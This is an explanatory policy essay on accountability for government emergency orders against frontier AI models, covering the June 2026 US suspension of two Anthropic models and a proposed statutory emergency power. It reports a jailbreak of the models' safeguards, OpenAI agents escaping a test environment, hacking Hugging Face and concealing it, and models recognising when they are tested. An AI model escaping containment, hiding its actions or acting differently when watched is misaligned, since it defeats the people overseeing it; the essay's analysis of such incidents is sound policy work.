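# Public accountability in government responses to frontier AI emergencies

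## What a frontier AI emergency is and what accountability requires

A frontier AI emergency is a situation in which one of the most capable AI models, or something people have discovered using it, seems to threaten severe harm sooner than ordinary rule-making could address it. A government may respond with an emergency order, a binding instruction to suspend, restrict or withdraw the model at short notice. The US Commerce Department issued one in June 2026, and the AI company Anthropic took two of its models offline to comply. Public accountability means that the officials behind such an order must explain and justify it to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. This is hard to arrange because the order rests on technical evidence that few people can check and that officials may have good reason to keep partly secret.

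### Models, tests and failures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many sorts of task, such as writing, programming and analyzing images. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. The developer is the company or body that trains the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

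Developers and government institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

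A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which open up a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in specific circumstances. The company holds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic was contesting an order when it wrote this, but if it is right, officials can learn very little from the mere existence of a jailbreak, since they could find one in any model.

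Specialists disagree about what loss of control means. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. A government deciding whether to step in also needs a broader definition, one that is met when a model is acting outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not intend or cannot readily stop. By the time a case met the strictest definition, the developer could no longer carry out a government order.

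### Three kinds of emergency

The trigger is the finding a government must make before it may issue an emergency order. What officials must prove depends on what has gone wrong.

When a jailbreak defeats a released model's safeguards, officials need to show that it works reliably, unlocks something harmful, and adds marginal risk, which is Bengio and colleagues' term for risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In the June 2026 case, Anthropic understood the order to rest on a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model and replied that other public models could do the same things without a jailbreak.

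A model can also escape its developer's control, even before release. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK House of Commons Library (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) got out of a test environment at the developer OpenAI in July 2026, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. In such a case, officials need evidence of which system acted, whether copies are still running and whether the developer can stop them. Logs can provide much of this, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the model would do it again. To judge that, officials have to turn to research on how models behave.

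That research is thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This label describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. None of the studies scored high on external validity, the extent to which findings carry over from the laboratory to real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, so officials now have stronger evidence than it graded. However, one incident does not show how likely another model is to attempt the same.

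In the remaining kind of emergency, somebody uses a model to discover something dangerous, though the model may work exactly as its developer intended. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used a model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, though neither attack affected systems in use. The government has to prove that such a discovery is real and that someone could exploit it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result needs more care to check. Even where a computer can check the proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem has been stated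 correctly. Withdrawing the model would not remove the knowledge, so officials would have to justify a withdrawal order by what people might find with the model next.

### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. This sense is narrower than the one in everyday political talk, where the word often just means good government, and an observer can test for it. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers. The actor may then face formal consequences, like a fine or a veto of the decision, or informal ones, like a ruined reputation. For Bovens, consequences must be possible but need not follow in every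 case. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

Bovens lists at least five types of forum. For a US emergency order, these would be roughly Congress and the voters (political), the courts (legal), auditors and inspectors general (administrative), fellow scientists (professional), and the users and civil society groups whom the order affects (social). They apply different standards. A court will ask whether the order was lawful and a scientist whether the jailbreak test was sound, and an order could easily satisfy one but not the other. The forums also have difficulty determining who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. An outside tester reports a flaw, an agency expert assesses it, lawyers draft the letter and a senior official signs it. Unless someone at the top answers for the whole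 decision, each person can blame another.

Accountability depends on the information that transparency makes available, but one can exist without much of the other. A government could publish every document behind an order and still answer to nobody if no forum had the job of examining them. A closed court that could see secret evidence and cancel the order would hold officials to account while the public saw almost nothing, though the public would have to trust the court. Consultation comes before a decision, and Bovens excludes it from accountability because it lacks judgment and consequences.

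Legitimacy concerns whether people accept a government's authority as rightful. Bovens treats it as an indirect benefit of accountability because people who can question officials and hear their reasons may be more willing to accept what those officials decide. An elected government acting under a valid law can be legitimate and still have to account for a particular shutdown. Officials' good character does not remove that obligation either. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which some officials have, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold them to account. A law on emergency powers has to provide the mechanism because nobody knows in advance who will use those powers.

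### How an emergency strains it

An official with only hours to decide may have little written reasoning to show afterwards, and some events may leave no time to decide at all. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that some losses of control could happen faster than humans can make decisions. For accidental ones, he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a breaker trips automatically, no official decides anything at the time, so somebody needs to explain the earlier decision about which conditions would trip it.

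Secrecy makes questioning harder. A full description of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for repeating it, and details of a software flaw help attackers until someone fixes the flaw. Intelligence agencies may also need to protect a source. The forum may therefore get only a summary written by the people it has to question.

Even with full access, few people could weigh the evidence. Uuk and colleagues had three authors rate each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. The result for situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". A judge or legislator choosing between two experts on a question like this has little basis for deciding.

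The developer has most of the facts, because it holds the model, the logs and many of the test results. It also has the most to lose from an order. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its own report after the Hugging Face break-in that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. A government cannot count on every developer to be that candid.

Finally, consequences may come too late to matter. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the June restrictions by June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Any forum that took longer would have been judging an order that no longer existed. A late judgment can still teach officials something, and Bovens counts learning among the main purposes of accountability, along with democratic control and the prevention of abuse.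 Few countries have prepared even for this kind of learning. Of the 24 whose readiness Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The case for acting first

A government may nonetheless be right to act first and explain later. Some harms are permanent. For example, a model's weights cannot be recalled once outsiders have copied them. Publishing the reasons in advance could show attackers what to try and how long they have. The government may also never get conclusive proof. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data can leave society exposed. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible research can ever produce realistic evidence of the most dangerous behaviors. No careful scientist would release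 a model onto the open internet to test whether it can copy itself. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, concludes that such uncertainty calls for a nimble approach and a fast response. If the shutdown is temporary and the feared harm is permanent, a mistaken shutdown seems less harmful than a mistaken delay.

Some shutdowns do more harm than others. Withdrawing a model takes it away from people who use it to find and repair software flaws. Gruetzemacher, who wants governments to prepare much harsher measures, such as cutting off networks or power, expects those measures to do extreme harm of their own. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest for a short suspension of one model, and it weakens as an order grows wider or lasts longer.

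Accountability, as Bovens defines it, is retrospective, so an official who acts on Monday and answers fully for it on Friday has met the duty. Urgency can excuse delaying the explanation but not omitting it.

### The 2024 preparedness proposal

Early work on AI emergencies focused on whether a government could act at all. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how well the US federal government could detect a threat, warn senior officials and respond. They examined three scenarios. In the first, a company hands much of its AI research to a new model, research speeds up about tenfold, and the company loses control as its staff stop understanding the experiments. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a similarly powerful model, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company trusts its safeguards and publishes a model's weights, but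 within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model helps people make biological weapons.

For the runaway research system, the paper's plan for the first 48 hours is to halt development, secure the weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. For the other two scenarios, the paper puts almost all the effort into prevention, since nobody can "unrelease" weights. More generally, an emergency order to the developer has no effect on copies that have been stolen or that the public has downloaded.

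Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations, including regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline, government auditors inside the companies, emergency drills, and response plans with triggers fixed in advance. Some of these would also serve accountability. A court could judge an order against a written trigger, and resident auditors would give the government a source of facts other than the company's management. But Wasil and colleagues did not argue for them on those grounds. They do not discuss public notice of an order, court review or a developer's right to appeal. They leave decisions after the first 48 hours mainly to the President and senior national security advisers, and they think it likely that the government would nationalize AI development. They mention being "accountable to the public" only once, in a footnote about the companies' accountability that quotes Right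 to Warn, an initiative by former employees of AI companies. Their emphasis is understandable for 2024, when US security officials had only recently begun to think about such scenarios.

Later work has extended this planning. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments and developers to protect model weights and build stronger safety cultures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes adding capability tests and thresholds to the four-stage system China already uses for natural disasters and epidemics. Gruetzemacher concentrates on containment and recovery, sets detection and verification aside, and argues that a response should still function when both work poorly. That makes sense for stopping a runaway system, but it also means officials could shut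 down a great deal because of an unverified finding, and they would most need to answer for their decisions afterwards in that situation.

Filling that gap starts well before any emergency, when legislators write the power and define its trigger. Once an alarm is raised, officials have to test the evidence, possibly with help from an independent verification organization, an outside body licensed to check developers' safety claims. They have to explain any order in a public notice that states its basis, scope and end date. They also need independent advisers, experts who interpret the evidence for the decision-maker and who neither work for the parties nor take their money. Courts, legislatures and investigators must then have a real chance to challenge the result. Users, smaller firms, US states, civil society and other governments also need a way to take part, because a shutdown affects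 far more than the developer and the government that ordered it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the US order of June 2026 as unprecedented. In Anthropic's view, the order fell short of a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

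## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and both were offline three days later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use the model to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

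### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about these models. In April, Anthropic had released a version of Mythos to only a dozen companies because it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of that order.

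It is less clear whether officials approved the release. A source close to Anthropic first said that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. By June 15, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company was claiming explicit approval. The government does not seem to have published anything that settles this.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.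 At least five more companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and the agency confirmed that users could get around the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

At about 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The formal order arrived in a letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad,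 and it covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. The next day, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

### How access came back

Anthropic executives met government researchers at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. Herrera and Nolan found that the two sides were at an impasse by Tuesday. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion, a startup that builds litigation software on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23. The law, however, leaves little room for suits over export controls.

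The government first eased the restrictions on Friday, June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) broke the news that Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and government agencies. He named them in an annex and did not publish the criteria for choosing them. His letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, but left the restrictions on Fable in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

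Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In a post on X that Miller quotes, he said that neither model needed an export license any longer. Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarizes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

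### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on X on Saturday, June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, he wrote, and Amodei had refused. By his account, the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly." *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon." Another official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable. In an interview with Fox Business, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness."

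Anthropic said it received an ultimatum with no details. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company said in a statement that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the public models that could do as much.

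In both versions, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down, and Anthropic argued that the jailbreak did not justify doing so. The versions differ on whether officials gave the company enough detail to act on, and on whether it refused to fix the jailbreak or only to withdraw the model. Most of the testimony comes from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, and nobody has published a record of the calls.

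Anthropic has disclosed much more technical information than the government has. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable did in Amazon's report. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. However, Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report. Its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not disclose that Fable had written exploit code until June 30. Officials could fairly object that the early description left out the most worrying part. They told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, a far more serious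 claim than anything Anthropic has conceded. Amazon declined to discuss details, so outsiders cannot check either description against its report.

### The reported Chinese access

A different reason for the order surfaced on June 13. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

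In a related complaint two days later, the White House told Axios that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that officials had threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before. A source close to Anthropic replied that the entity was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan give the background, drawing partly on The Washington Post. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

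Semafor later treated its own report and the Korean case as the same matter. If that is right, the "access" probably involved a dispute over whom Anthropic had let in, rather than a break-in.

The Chinese concern would help explain the scope of the order. A way around Fable's safeguards gives little to Mythos users, who had fewer safeguards to begin with and whom Anthropic had already selected. Suspicion about who was using Mythos would be a reason to restrict it too. The partial return on June 26 fits this reading. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks," the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them, and he restored Mythos to a list of named institutions. But officials in a hurry may simply have written the order broadly.

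### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a tool of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS uses such letters to notify a company confidentially that it now needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary regulation.

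These letters are normally narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes their regular use against sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, where a letter requires a license for dealings with specific customers. The government often follows up with broader, public restrictions. The June letter, however, covered every foreign national, for products that had been under no export controls. One provision Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to a user in Canada. He also cited a power in the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technology. The Miami Herald reported that the department had never used that power.

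It is also uncertain whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A copy of the model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. According to the essay, the treatment of ordinary software is a poor precedent for that argument. The regulations do not count giving a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as a deemed export, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

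Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Some answers, such as those containing information necessary for developing hacking tools, might count as controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute. On this theory, the order's legality depended on evidence the government had not disclosed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

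### What the public knew, and when

The public learned little of this from the government. Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter and published it on June 16. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that there was still no official explanation on June 18.

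That day two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would be used to decide on restoring the models. They requested a response by June 26, in a classified meeting if necessary. No reply appears to be public.

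The fullest official account came from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 15 (Govly, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. There had been no interagency review, and he said that an "is informed" letter did not require one. The House members had asked specifically about the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology, but Kessler did not address that provision in his reported answers.

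When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. His answer is awkward for the government because Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached this view. Without a published assessment, nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI supported the shutdown.

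| | June 12 | July 1 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unspecified "national security authorities" | Two provisions cited in the leaked letter | The same, plus Kessler's statement that the letter needed no interagency review |
| Evidence | Anthropic's description of a narrow jailbreak | Press reports of Amazon's findings and an NSA check; Anthropic's comparison with other models | Kessler's statement that the government makes its own assessments; none published |
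| Trigger | None stated | None stated; unnamed sources pointed to the jailbreak and to Chinese access | "Risks of the dissemination of the model," with no threshold |
| Remedy | None stated | A new classifier and a list of commitments | No further criteria known |
| Reason for restoration | Not applicable | Lutnick's statements that safeguards were adequate and that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable | No fuller explanation known |

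Anthropic supplied most of the technical detail in the July column. It trained the new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before Lutnick lifted the controls. That would explain why Fable came back, but not how officials resolved their concern about China.

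### Defenders and critics

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests for restricting a model: whether it adds risk beyond what other models already pose, and whether it has a sensitive capability at all. Anthropic's defense depends on the first test. Hoefer thinks the second is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because proof that a capability is new may come only after the capability has spread. The second test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but nearly every frontier model would fail it.

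Defenders can also point to the result. Within three weeks Fable was back with the reported hole mostly closed, and Anthropic had promised to give the government more early access to future models and to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the response had been commendably fast. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, and he rejects the common fear among allies that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe.

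Many critics accept that governments need such a power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that licensing may be necessary but calls this decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight calls export control the "least answerable instrument" available. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. That would leave officials with worse evidence in the next emergency. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, doubts that either side has an answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls push foreign buyers toward rival technology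 and that no technical fix is permanent.

Lutnick's order is also hard to defend as a brief precaution, because it had no end date and barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem.

The charge that the government singled Anthropic out rests mainly on the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the administration labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that cutting ties had been right. Sacks insisted that the disputes were unrelated. In late August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The U.S. District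 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence in that case, "The record is slim." The ruling makes retaliation in June more plausible, but it concerned a different department and a different decision.

The government may also have had an innocent reason for treating Anthropic differently. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. At the government's request, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, also limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. But the government made this request before OpenAI's general launch, whereas it acted against Anthropic after a general launch and with an order backed by criminal penalties. Officials attribute Anthropic's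 treatment to its failure to cooperate, and they have published no standard for comparing the two cases.

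## Writing the emergency power before it is needed

Lutnick based his June order on export law because Congress had never written a power to shut down an AI model. On July 23, six weeks later, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill that contains one. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers routine oversight of developers, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency.

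Trahan has since announced a revised bill, releasing a summary on November 19 and promising the full text later (Targeted News Service). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management website, says the revised bill would also create an Office of AI Security, make developers report more kinds of incident and allow fines for near misses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision would still let the government block dangerous models but would no longer override stronger state laws, which the July bill would have done in some areas. Obernolte has not signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking. The deadlines and penalties below come from the July text. Neither version is law, and H.R. 9925 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

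### What triggers an order

Section 8 allows an order when a model's development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

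These figures measure only the size of the harm. The risk of that harm must be "foreseeable and material," but the bill attaches no probability to those words. The bill also weakens "imminent" by defining it as "present or impending" and applying it to the risk rather than the harm. If a model could plausibly help someone build a weapon next year, a Secretary who wanted to act early could use this definition to argue that the risk is already present, although a court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent."

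A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, but a final order needs a written finding that gives the factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a department that published none would have to explain less. A deadline for publishing them would remove this incentive to withhold them.

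### Who decides

The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints, but makes the decision alone. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* shows that the Under Secretary would also be busy with other duties, including writing rules, licensing independent verification organizations and reviewing developers' safety reports.

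Having a single decision-maker makes accountability easier because it is clear who is responsible, which avoids Bovens's problem of many hands. But the Secretary who issues the order would also judge it, by picking the hearing officer, if there is one, and ruling on requests to lift the restrictions.

Some members of Congress would put a different department in charge. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a competing proposal from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. An article posted by Lieu's office adds that the secretary would consult the director of national intelligence. Homeland Security has more experience with attacks on infrastructure. Commerce has the government's model testers, but it is also responsible for promoting American business,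 and it issued the June order.

The FRONTIER Act would stop officials from choosing whichever department suits them. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore an order issued on that ground under any other law, and could sue to have a court declare it invalid.

The Secretary does not have to act, though. An independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But these organizations oversee only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company's model could be just as dangerous, and no outside body would have a duty to report the risk.

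### What the order may cover

An emergency order can cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release. A model can do harm before its developer sells it to anyone, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test environment in July. A power limited to products on the market would not have covered those agents.

Under the bill, the Secretary can restrict all use of a model, bar only particular users or purposes, or impose a restriction that lasts only while a certain safeguard is missing. In June, this power would have let the Secretary keep Fable 5 offline until Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, without taking Mythos 5 away from its selected partners. The bill also doesn't count access for testing as deployment, so outside researchers could keep examining a model that the public could no longer use. Lutnick's order, by contrast, locked out some of Anthropic's own researchers.

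To prevent evasion, an order restricting a model also applies to versions that have been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models, unless the Secretary provides otherwise. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This is sensible when the dangerous ability is likely to carry over, but it could also restrict a small, harmless model whose developer had used the restricted model to generate training examples.

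Section 8 allows only suspensions and restrictions. It contains no express power to order a developer to delete weights or help recover stolen copies. An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

### How long it lasts and who has to prove what

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain this in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The bill doesn't specify how much notice or time to fix the problem the developer must get, so an hour might be enough. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

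The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase. In the federal contracting rules for suspending a contractor, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If a tribunal adopted that meaning, the government's burden of proof would be light.

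After the hearing, or if the developer never asks for one, the Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final order that lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals, so repeated renewals could keep a model offline for years.

Once the case reaches court, the burden in practice shifts to the developer. A court generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The court can then set aside the final order only if that order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the Secretary would never have to persuade a judge that the danger was more likely than not.

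The order must state from the start what would end it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the restrictions once those conditions are met, or to whatever extent the model would no longer present the risk. A developer can request this at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days. These requirements may be the most useful part of Section 8, because they give the developer something specific to do and everyone else a standard for judging a refusal, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

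A violation would cost up to $10 million, and each day would count as a new violation. Someone who willfully breaks an order could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. These amounts alone might not deter the largest developers, but the prison term probably would.

### The June case under Section 8

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on June 12, a jailbreak of a model with strong cyber abilities would not have met the threshold by itself. Officials would have had to connect the jailbreak to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

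They could not have done so if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic maintains, but an attack on that scale is plausible if it was as serious as officials told Fox Business. A widely cited US government estimate put the cost of the 2017 NotPetya malware at about $10 billion. But much of that was lost business, and the bill leaves unclear whether a company's downtime counts as property damage.

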